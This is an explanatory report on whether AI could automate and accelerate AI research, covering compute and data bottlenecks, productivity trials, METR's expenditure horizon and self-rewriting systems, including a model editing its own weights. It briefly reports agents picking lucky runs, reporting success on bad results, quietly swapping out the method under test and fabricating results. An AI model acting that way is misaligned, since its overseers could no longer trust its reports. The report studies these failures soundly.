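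Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates from the findings that, without growing compute, algorithmic efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, with nearly all of that slower progress coming from the Transformer. Davidson and Houlden's forecast already allowed for this effect, so subtracting it from their forecast would count it twice. There may also be many methods that work only at today's scale and that nobody has had time to find. In that case, a software loop that started now could go further than past progress suggests.

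The evidence on choosing experiments better is weaker. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems conduct experimental research, compared Claude Opus 5.0 at different amounts of reasoning. The more it reasoned, the more compute-efficient the methods it found. A setup that pushed its reasoning beyond the normal maximum made the methods 1.38 times as efficient, at a 53% higher total cost, but the 95% interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so this last increase in reasoning may have brought no gain. More thinking seems to replace some compute, but this is far from showing that a thousand times as much thinking could replace most of it.

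More efficient code would help, but only up to a point. Denain and Wu assume that final pretraining runs use 15% to 35% of their chips' theoretical maximum speed. Experiments usually do worse because chips sit idle between runs and while people deal with failed jobs. Even perfect use of the chips would make pretraining only about three to seven times as fast, and no real program achieves that. Further gains would have to come from making experiments smaller or more informative.

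How companies use their compute shows that experiments matter, but not whether AI could manage with fewer of them. Final training runs also took a minority of research compute at two smaller Chinese developers, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Not all of the rest goes to testing ideas, since some is used for synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. A company that uses 90% of its research compute outside final training runs could need every experiment or could be wasting much of that compute.

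In April 2025, Davidson estimated a 10–40% chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, software alone could raise effective training compute by a factor of at least 100,000 in under a year. Gundlach and colleagues have since published their results, and the lower half of that range now seems more reasonable. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on compute as mixed. Nobody knows whether experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but if they must, the limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible.

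### How much of the progress came from data

Researchers' usual measures of algorithmic efficiency also include gains from better training data, so Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the term "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer.

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues that data explains a large part of the gains attributed to algorithms. The Chinese model Qwen3 has almost the same design and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better, mostly because its developers used more training data and chose data much closer to the tasks people test. Millidge admits that the essay offers little systematic evidence, but it proposes a good test, which is to train old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute and see which change helps more.

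In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one public recipe for building a model and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on different combinations of recipes and datasets. Over that period, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The gains were mostly independent, so a new recipe didn't need new data to be useful.

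The largest runs used about $10^{19}$ operations, and this scale, tiny by current standards, probably favours data. A small model has less capacity to spare for low-quality data, so it benefits more from careful filtering than a large one. Many changes to the recipe were valuable mainly because they made large training runs possible, and a small experiment can't measure that benefit. Patel and Han also scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, and harder ones might have rewarded different data.

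Even if most of the progress did come from data, AI might be able to keep improving the data. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out to Patel and Han that many past improvements are the kind an automated researcher could find by testing, such as training on differently filtered data and comparing the results. But most of these datasets are selections from the same copy of the web, and the gains from selecting more carefully are limited. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet data will also grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress.

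### Data for checkable tasks

AI can produce a great deal of its own training data where a computer can check the answers, as in much of mathematics and programming. Much of AI research is similar, because an AI can change a training method, run it and measure the result. Reliable checking still takes resources, but people don't have to write each example.

Transformer's July 2026 article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* makes the case that this won't be enough. Tom Reed, formerly of the research organization GovAI, argues that AI research involves many skills that people learn from experience and rarely write down, such as judging which experiments are worthwhile, coordinating dozens of projects and running huge computing clusters. He expects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, the first recordings wouldn't be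 good enough and developers would need time to learn to use them. He thinks such delays could add several years.

Peter McIntyre's experience supports part of this. His company builds practice environments in which frontier models learn by trial and error, and he says that the supply of human experts strongly limits the work. For example, to train models to resist malicious instructions, the company needs skilled attackers to design the tasks, and their number is limited. This is good evidence about current methods, but it may be less relevant to a period in which AI systems are among the best experts.

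Forethought replied to the data objection in a 2026 article that separates the amount of data from its quality and its coverage (the range of skills it contains). Forethought doesn't expect the amount to be a problem, because better algorithms reach the same capability with less data and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment.

The article treats data quality as a more serious concern. So far, developers have improved their data largely by drawing on human knowledge, for instance by paying experts to demonstrate a task. Once AI is better than the experts, it has to create better examples itself, perhaps by thinking for a long time about each one. Data coverage is also a problem, because human writing won't explain techniques that AI has only just invented. Today's models learned about the Transformer from many tutorials, discussions and programs, but its replacement won't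 have such material.

Forethought expects these problems to slow the loop but not to stop it from accelerating, because they make every step harder by about the same amount. For example, if two successive steps would have taken four months and one month, and each now takes 50% longer, they take six months and one and a half months. But if the slowdown grew from 50% on the first step to 500% on the second, both steps would take six months and the loop would not accelerate. The slowdown could grow in this way if checking becomes much harder as the work moves further beyond what people understand. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of a software explosion. That seems somewhat overconfident without any direct measurements.

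It concedes that, before the loop takes off, a lack of suitable data could delay the automation of research considerably, even if it did little to slow progress afterwards. Good programming data is plentiful, but data that teaches research judgement is much scarcer. If skills learned in one set of tasks continue to transfer poorly to others, developers may have to build training data separately for most parts of AI research.

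### Data from the physical world

A model can't learn how a drug affects patients by checking its own answers. Chan and colleagues expect progress in fields such as biology to depend more on real-world feedback, which is slower, noisier and more expensive. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars have taken decades, partly because safety limits how quickly developers can test changes on real roads.

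Forethought responds that the software loop could first find a much better way of learning. People learn to drive with only about 20 hours of practice, so learning from little data is possible. Learning methods can also transfer between tasks even when trained networks don't. The method that trains a network to play chess can train another to play Go, and the Transformer works for images and sound as well as text. With an efficient enough method, AI might learn most jobs from modest amounts of data. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their work for four months, they would provide more than 300 years of experience.

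This is plausible for office work, though companies may refuse to hand over the records. It is less convincing for work where the data doesn't exist yet. Learning faster from each patient doesn't make a slow disease progress faster, and a trial of a drug against ageing may take decades however intelligent its designers are.

A shortage of data from the physical world wouldn't stop AI from improving at AI research, since that work happens on computers. It would make the narrow acceleration described earlier more likely, with rapid gains in programming and mathematics but slower ones in medicine and manufacturing.

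### A randomized experiment

Past spending data can't show how well AI labour replaces compute, because companies increased both together and chose the amounts for their own reasons. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each improves the algorithms. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomized trials to measure $\sigma$. The most informative design would vary both inputs, giving some teams more AI labour, some more compute, some both and some neither.

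A tenfold increase in labour would probably be too small to tell the theories apart. In the earlier table, the predicted speedup ranges from 1.8 times, if the ceiling is two, to 3.2 times, if there is no ceiling. With 1,000 times the labour, the range is 2 to 32. No company could hire that many people for a test, but it could assign thousands of AI agents to one team. It would have to count the chips running the agents separately from the chips used for experiments.

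The teams would also have to show that their improvements work in large models, since the best method in small training runs may not be the best at larger scale. Ho and Whitfill note that testing this at the frontier takes as much compute as a frontier training run, so very few organizations could do it. Companies could start more cheaply by publishing how they divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues list this breakdown among the most useful figures companies could release.

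## Experiments that measure how well AI does AI research

Researchers have proposed experiments that vary AI labour and compute separately, but have not yet run them. They have run randomized trials on the simpler question of whether people finish their work faster when they are allowed to use AI. Most of these trials involve ordinary programming, which is only part of AI research.

### Trials with and without AI

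In a 2024 trial at Google, AI features cut the time 96 software engineers needed for one complex task by about 21%, though with a wide margin of error. Paradis, Grey and colleagues, who report the trial in *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), warn that the figure may not hold for other tools or later dates. Becker, Rush and colleagues note that tasks invented for an experiment usually require little knowledge of an existing project, so they ran a trial for METR on real work, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025).

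Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks in open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. The developers described the tasks before the flip, so AI couldn't make them look more productive by writing longer code or splitting the work into smaller pieces. When allowed AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best tools available between February and June 2025.

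Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. The tools have changed so much since then that this result is now mostly of historical interest. But it is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them, including the fourfold uplift that Anthropic staff reported.

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) found that the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial now needed 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers needed 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change.

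By then, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join the trial, and 30% to 50% of those who did join said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse.

This kind of selection can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save 80% of the time on three of them and 5% on the other seven. Across all ten, AI would save 27.5% of the time. If the developer leaves out the three tasks that AI helps with most, the trial would measure a saving of only 5%. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than the measured one, but doesn't know by how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis,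 estimates speedups of 5% to 25%, depending on what it assumes about the missing tasks and developers. Some of those assumptions were deliberately chosen to favour AI.

Randomization is the best way to tell whether AI caused a difference, but a trial takes months, and the models keep improving while it runs. It is also getting harder to decide what a trial should measure, because developers now start an agent on one task and work on another while the agent runs, which makes the hours spent on each task unclear. METR is considering shorter and better-paid trials, fixed tasks that every participant must do, and having some developers work without AI on all their tasks instead of ruling out AI for individual tasks.

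*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a small study, used a task closer to research itself. Five people tried to reproduce the computations behind 20 published papers. With AI, they worked faster and recovered better when they got stuck. However, all five were co-authors and knew when they were using AI, and the study could not check whether their reproductions were correct.

### AI against human researchers

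Other experiments compare what AI achieves working alone with what people achieve. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites the system card for Mythos Preview, the report on a model's abilities and risks that a company publishes when it releases the model. According to the card, Mythos Preview also completed two of three AI research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours.

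In the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concludes that the model is "not close" to substituting for its research scientists and engineers, especially the senior ones. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5 in July.

These findings are compatible because the tests, like METR's time-horizon tasks, don't require the AI to choose the problem. People also write the starting code and decide how to score the answer. Code that nobody has tried hard to speed up leaves a lot of room for easy gains. Work can also pass automatic scoring even when people would reject it. METR found that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark.

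Anthropic gave the AI more freedom in an experiment it published in April 2026. Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with each other. The score was how much of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97%.

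The result is impressive, but the agents worked for 800 hours in total, about ten times the hours two people work in a normal week, and used about $18,000 of compute. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

### The expenditure horizon

A fairer comparison would count all the costs and start from code that people had already worked hard to improve. In July 2026, METR (2026) tried such a comparison with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

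METR defines an agent's *expenditure horizon* as the budget at which the agent and human researchers achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. Measuring this horizon is close to a direct test of whether research is automatable, which by Cunningham and colleagues' definition requires AI to match people at the same cost. An agent that outperformed people at every budget would have no expenditure horizon. By many definitions, AI research would be automated once agents did so in every part of it.

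To estimate the human labor involved, METR interviewed two of the most prolific contributors about six of their records. Together, the six took about 142 hours and made training 9.8% faster. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours for the other records, then raised those estimates because the model's figures for these six were too low. METR estimated that each 1% speedup took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

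Surprisingly, this cost stayed about the same while the code became twice as fast. In Jones's equation, that would mean a $\beta$ close to zero, with ideas getting little or no harder to find. METR doubts this would hold over a wider range, and the estimates of human time are rough.

METR then gave six models up to $10,000 and up to five days each to improve the record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR reran their code, because the models had only picked out lucky runs. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and had a horizon of $2,300. Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster and had a horizon of $3,300, which would pay for about 22 hours of human work. The human contributors had spent a total of about 1,650 hours on the contest.

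The horizons depend a great deal on the assumed human cost:

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The figures also include some speedups that the contest wouldn't accept. Its maintainer would have kept only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's, because some of the changes worked only for the exact target in the contest. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data but called most of the agents' work "mostly fiddling with knobs". On the other hand, METR's setup probably wasted money. Experiments made up about 70–90% of the cost of most runs, whereas the human figure leaves out compute. METR thinks cheaper experiments wouldn't change the horizons much, since the agents' progress was already levelling off.

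Each contributor had spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on compute across all their records, and one said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." This is some evidence against the compute bottleneck, but NanoGPT needs unusually little compute, as one training run takes less than two minutes. In an earlier note, METR (2026) also warns that training a model with 124 million parameters probably looks very different from training one with more than 100 billion.

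In a public contest, the models' training data may also include information about the answers. METR threw out runs that started from a 2024 record because the models seemed to have been trained on information about later improvements. It found no sign of this in the runs that started from the 2026 record.

### Why agents start fast and then slow down

In these tests, agents tend to beat people on small budgets and lose on large ones. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain this by comparing possible improvements to apples on a tree. An agent is like a robot that picks quickly but can only reach the low branches, while a person picks slowly but can reach the whole tree. The share of apples left on the tree is

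$$\lambda e^{-r_H x_H - r_A x_A} + (1-\lambda)e^{-r_H x_H}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of apples the robot can reach, $x_H$ and $x_A$ are the amounts spent on people and the robot, and $r_H$ and $r_A$ are the rates at which they find apples.

Suppose a tree has 100 apples and the robot can reach 30 of them. For each $1,000 spent, let $r_A$ be 1 and $r_H$ be 0.1, so the robot finds the apples within its reach ten times as fast as a person does. If only one of them works on the tree, they pick:

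| Amount spent | Apples picked by the robot | Apples picked by a person |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 19 | 10 |
| $3,000 | 29 | 26 |
| $4,000 | 29 | 33 |
| $10,000 | 30 | 63 |

The person overtakes the robot at about $3,400, which is the robot's expenditure horizon. The first $3,000 run of the robot brings in 29 apples, and a second $3,000 run adds only one or two more. The best plan in this example is to spend about $1,350 on the robot and everything after that on people. The switch comes well before $3,400 because by then an extra dollar spent on the robot brings in far fewer apples than one spent on a person.

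In the earlier models of the feedback loop, a better AI speeds up research for as long as people use it. In the apple-picking model, each new AI instead brings a one-time jump, and progress then returns to the human rate until a more capable AI arrives. Self-improvement keeps accelerating only if each generation improves the next by more than the previous generation improved it. Whether that happens depends on how many fairly easy improvements are still undiscovered, which nobody knows.

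A human contributor to NanoGPT invented Muon, a new method for adjusting a model's parameters, which cut training time by 21%. Developers have since used Muon to train models with up to a trillion parameters. Two typical AI contributions, a faster library call and a way to avoid storing intermediate results, each cut training time by about 1%.

The agents' limit is less sharp than in the model. In METR's tests, the newer agents kept finding improvements even after spending thousands of dollars, and each doubling of spending brought a roughly similar gain. The model also leaves out the possibility that people's discoveries may let agents find improvements they couldn't find before. And if developers release better agents every few months, the jumps could look like steady, faster progress.

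### Choosing the next step

Deep improvements depend partly on choosing what to try. To test how well Claude does this, Anthropic reviewed real sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments at which the researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's. Suggestions from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, were judged better 51% of the time, compared with 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

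This result doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, and Anthropic doesn't claim it does. The person had chosen badly in all 129 cases, so a second researcher would probably often have done better too. Claude may also prefer suggestions that resemble its own. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, because both models took the same kind of test. But with 129 cases, each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points, so the true improvement could be much smaller or larger.

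### Whole research projects

In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) tried to have AI write four machine-learning papers from start to finish. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed the ideas and planned the experiments, and people chose which ideas to pursue. Claude Code, a programming agent, wrote the code and most of the text.

Three of the four attempts failed. One was meant to combine a learned simulation of an environment with a method for searching through possible actions. Training hit a time limit after 1% of its steps, and the agent replaced the method with a simpler, standard one, so the project no longer tested its original idea. Agents also used outdated software despite clear instructions, forgot earlier decisions and reported success when the results were plainly bad. One agent went ahead with a comparison even though the standard method used for comparison performed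 95% below its published level.

The fourth attempt produced a paper showing that a proposed way of detecting attacks on AI safeguards doesn't work well. A conference that required AI systems as first authors accepted it, along with 47 of the other 253 valid submissions. Even this project needed a person to notice that some of the output was faulty. Four projects are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the models used are now old.

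In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran a better test on newer models and found similar problems. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, and asked the researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credit for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both of the agents' papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

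Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The AI reviewers they consulted never recommended acceptance and raised many of the problems that the authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. A feedback loop therefore needs both a signal that separates good work from bad and an AI that knows what to do when its work is bad.

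The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also studied only two papers, though a run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of them showed nearly all the same failures. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) covers 800 attempts at 100 research tasks and finds that eight AI systems shared the same core failures but made up results at very different rates. This suggests that developers could reduce fabrication fairly soon, but that the other problems may take longer.

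Anthropic argues that weak judgement may not hold AI research back very much, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This is plausible, but the NanoGPT contest should suit agents well, because it has a clear score and progress comes largely from small improvements. The best agent in the contest still did only about as much as a person could do in three working days.

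## Systems built to rewrite themselves

The agents in the NanoGPT contest tried to improve someone else's training code. Researchers have also built systems that modify their own code, and recently one that edits its own parameters. Nearly all of these systems repeatedly propose a change to themselves, test the changed version, and keep it only if it does better. The next round starts from what they kept. They work roughly like a Gödel machine, but use tests instead of proofs to decide which changes to keep.

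Recursive self-improvement depends on whether a system's changes last beyond the task at hand, help with other tasks, and make the system better at finding further changes. A chatbot that revises an essay three times improves the essay without changing itself. Most of the systems below keep their changes, and several of the changes help with unfamiliar tasks. There is much less evidence that the systems get better at finding further changes.

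### Changing the program around the model

Most self-rewriting systems change the language model's harness rather than the model itself, because harness code is readable and a new version needs no training. In an early example, *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) started with a short program, the "improver", which prompts a language model for better versions of a piece of code and returns the one that scores highest. The improver is also code, so they ran it on itself, and each improver produced the next. They scored each improver by how much it could improve solutions to a test problem that involved working out a hidden rule from noisy examples.

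The average score rose over several rounds with GPT-4 as the language model, but fell with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. An improver that GPT-4 developed this way also beat the original on five other problems. The score rose from 21% to 75% on random logic puzzles, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a difficult assignment problem.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the cycle to a much larger program, a coding agent. The first agent has only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive. That agent studies the logs of its benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The new version attempts ten benchmark tasks, and more if it does well. It enters the archive if it still runs and can still edit code. The system keeps mediocre versions too, because a change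 that brings no gain now may make a better one possible later.

After 80 rounds, the best score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages. The language models stayed the same, so the whole gain came from improvements to the harness, such as better editing tools and better handling of long inputs.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents AIDE², a system that rewrites an agent that does experimental research. This agent tries many versions of a training script or an algorithm and builds on the promising ones. A second agent reads its code and past results and proposes a rewrite. The rewritten agent then works through a set of AI research tasks, and AIDE² keeps the new version only if its average score beats the best so far. Every version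 gets the same budget, so none can score higher by using more resources. The scores come from hidden data, which makes it harder for an agent to score well by tuning its answers to the test.

In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. Its score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of a production agent that the company Weco AI had developed over two years. Luck could account for some of those seven successes. If all the versions were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, a series of 100 scores would still set about four new records after the first, on average. Two more runs kept two and four rewrites, respectively.

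The better evidence comes from four benchmarks that were not used in the selection. The final agent beat the starting agent on all four and at least matched the production agent. One of the four, on weather forecasting, was unlike any of the selection tasks. Some of the useful changes were mundane. The starting agent put its whole history into every prompt, while the final agent used short summaries. On two of the benchmarks this made prompts about 50 times shorter, which can leave more of a fixed budget for trying things.

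All of these systems use task scores to decide what to keep. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, a system that removes the scores from the loop. The paper's co-authors include Jürgen Schmidhuber, the inventor of the Gödel machine. ELITE lists seven weaknesses in the current agent's code and writes a separate version to address each one. Automatic checks remove any version that doesn't compile or run properly. ELITE then compares the code of the remaining versions, works out which changes fit together, and writes a single new agent that combines them. If this agent passes a stricter set of checks, it replaces the old one. During the run, ELITE receives no information about how well any version solves benchmark tasks.

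The table compares ELITE with the Darwin Gödel Machine and a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine. All three started from the same agent and used the same language model.

| System | SWE-bench Pro, 60 tasks | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Hours taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 16 |
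| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 5 |

The two Gödel machines used the 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks to choose their agents, and Ren and colleagues then scored the agents on the same 60 tasks. On the other two benchmarks, those agents did about as well as the starting agent, so most of their gains were apparently specific to the 60 tasks. ELITE couldn't fit itself to the tasks because it had no access to the results, and its gains carried over better to the other benchmarks. It scored lower on the 60 tasks, but by only one or two tasks.

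ELITE's harnesses also seem to remain useful after a change of model, which matters because developers replace their models every few months. Ren and colleagues took the harness that ELITE had built with a DeepSeek model and ran it with a Qwen model. The harness did better on all three benchmarks than those the other two systems had built with DeepSeek.

ELITE still depends on its automatic checks. Without them, its final agents did worse than the starting agent on all three benchmarks. It may also help that language models were trained on a lot of agent code and can recognize a sensible design by reading it. That would help much less in judging a new training method, where even experts usually have to run the experiment.

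### Editing the weights

Editing a model's parameters, or weights, directly is harder, because it is rarely clear which changes would help. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a first, limited exception. The researchers gave Qwen3.5 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, access to its own weights and to its graded answers on practice math problems. The model writes code to inspect and change the weights. It can also run itself up to 20 times per session, either to read its internal states or to compare the edited and unedited versions on the same problems. The setup blocks ordinary training, so every new weight value comes from code the model wrote.

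In the main series of sessions, the surrounding software tests the finished edit once on 256 reserved problems, and the model then decides whether to submit it. The best edit raised one setting by 0.5 in 48 of the model's layers, which, according to the model, makes those layers forget faster. On 490 new problems, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 63.8%. The share of answers that hit the length limit fell from 33.6% to 26.1%, so the edit probably helped mainly by letting the model finish more of its answers, not by making it better at mathematics.

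The model could also repair a copy of itself. Fan and colleagues overwrote eight rows of one matrix with strong noise, after which the copy solved none of 200 problems. The undamaged model found the matrix and capped its extreme values, and the copy then solved 33.0% of the problems, compared with 58.5% for the original. The model had tested the repair only on text, but the copy's accuracy on image tasks also rose, from 7.3% to 70.2%. The damage was fairly easy to spot, though, because the largest weight in the damaged matrix was 1,397 times the median, and no other matrix the model checked had a ratio above about 162.

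As with the Self-Taught Optimizer, weaker models didn't benefit. A model with 2 billion parameters made no edits, and models with 4 and 9 billion broke themselves. The 9-billion model submitted an edit that took its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. It had tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests couldn't reveal any loss. Each of the smaller models had only one session on its own weights, so this is weak evidence about how large a model must be to have the ability.

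The 27-billion-parameter model began each of its eight sessions from the original weights, so each edit replaced the previous one instead of building on it. Five sessions ended without a submitted edit, and the other three produced edits that improved on the original's accuracy by 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points, in that order. Fan and colleagues describe accuracy as only rising over the sessions, which makes the result sound more recursive than it is. The rising order could easily be chance, because three unequal results in random order will be in rising order one time in six. They leave it to future work to have an edited model make the next edit.

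### Changing the training process and the hardware

A model can also change its weights indirectly, by influencing how it is trained. In SEAL, a 2025 system, reinforcement learning first teaches a model to write useful training examples. The model then writes its own examples and chooses some of the training settings, and ordinary training updates its weights.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, works on the training code. Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the best programs become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve has sped up parts of the training of Gemini models themselves. The gain lasts because developers can reuse the faster code for later models. But faster code by itself only produces the same model sooner or more cheaply. It yields a better improver if the developer spends the savings on more training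 or experiments. People also designed most of the search procedure in systems of this type, as Srikanth and colleagues note.

The next step would be an agent that rewrites its training program, trains a new model and hands the work over to it. Zhang and colleagues had this in mind for the Darwin Gödel Machine but didn't try it because training a model takes so much compute. Improving hardware takes even longer. 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese survey of the field, reports that OpenAI has used AI to improve chip designs, but a better design can't speed up the next round of improvement until someone manufactures the chips.

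### Whether improved systems are better at improving

Researchers could directly test whether a system is recursive in Liu and colleagues' sense by having the original and improved agents each make further changes and comparing their progress.

Zhang and colleagues ran a version of this test by comparing the full Darwin Gödel Machine, in which improved agents made the changes, with a system in which the original agent made them all. The full system did better, which is probably the best evidence so far that improving the agent that makes the changes leads to better results. However, the original agent was deliberately basic, and an agent that starts with a crude editing tool can easily get better at editing itself. The rules for choosing which agent to modify were also fixed, so that part of the process could not improve.

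The same experiment relies on the assumption that an agent with a higher coding score will be better at modifying itself. This is plausible because self-modification is a coding task, but a good programmer may still be bad at deciding what to build. The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore scores an agent partly by how well its descendants perform. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) calls this measure "clade-level metaproductivity", where a clade is an agent together with its descendants. It reflects an agent's ability to improve itself more directly than a coding score does, but in Ren and colleagues' comparison the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved only one more of the 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks than the Darwin Gödel Machine.

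AIDE² is less recursive than its description suggests. In the main run, Weco's production agent proposed every rewrite, and the agent it was rewriting never took over that role. Srikanth and colleagues tested such a handover separately, in what they call an "ignition test". The agent AIDE² had reached by step 47 and the production agent each spent 50 rounds improving the same starting agent, with three runs apiece. The average final scores were 0.780 for the evolved agent and 0.782 for the production agent.

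The evolved agent's runs got close to their final level after about 20 rounds, compared with about 40 for the production agent. Halving the number of rounds would be a large improvement, but three runs are too few to tell whether the difference is real. Srikanth and colleagues, who didn't do more runs because of the cost, call the result inconclusive. It doesn't necessarily conflict with the Darwin Gödel Machine result, because the production agent was much stronger than the basic agent in that experiment.

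In one run of ELITE that Ren and colleagues examined in detail, the first accepted update raised the score on the 60 tasks from 60.0% to 81.7%. Four more updates added only 5.0 points, or three tasks, and the score fell twice along the way. This looks more like a single early jump than gains that compound. The evidence is indirect, and it isn't conclusive because an agent that already solves more than 80% of the tasks has little room left to show improvement.

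### The checking bottleneck

Every round needs a test that can distinguish a real improvement from luck, and this gets harder as the improvements get smaller. Suppose an agent solves about half of its tasks. By the usual rule of two standard errors, distinguishing a gain of 10 percentage points from chance takes about 200 independent tasks per version, and a gain of one point takes about 20,000. Giving both versions the same tasks reduces these numbers, but halving the gain still roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed.

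The three edits that the 27-billion-parameter model submitted show how misleading a cheap test can be.

| Session | Gain in the check before submission | Gain on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 2 | 6.6 points | 4.0 points |
| 8 | 2.5 points | 6.6 points |

The edits from sessions 1 and 8 scored the same in the check, although session 8's edit was far more useful. If the system had kept only the edit with the highest check score, it would have chosen session 2's and discarded the best one. Chance probably explains part of this, since the standard errors in the check were between 1.2 and 1.5 points. The check also allowed only a quarter of the answer length used in the final evaluation, which made it faster but meant it measured something slightly different.

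Checking takes a lot of computation even when it is unreliable. In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) measured how many tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, self-improving agents use to improve themselves. They ran several methods with two different language models on two series of tasks, 105 in software repositories and 89 on the command line. In the three methods that tested candidate changes to the agent's skills or harness, checking took 75% to 94% of the tokens used for self-improvement. Self-improvement also used more tokens than the tasks themselves. With one of the models, a method called EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to retest versions it already had, while the 89 command-line tasks took 182 million.

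In a much simpler method, the model revised a short note after every four tasks, describing what it could learn from its recent failures, and adopted the new note without testing it. This method matched or beat the accuracy of the three more elaborate methods with both models on both series, and used 66% to 71% fewer tokens on average.

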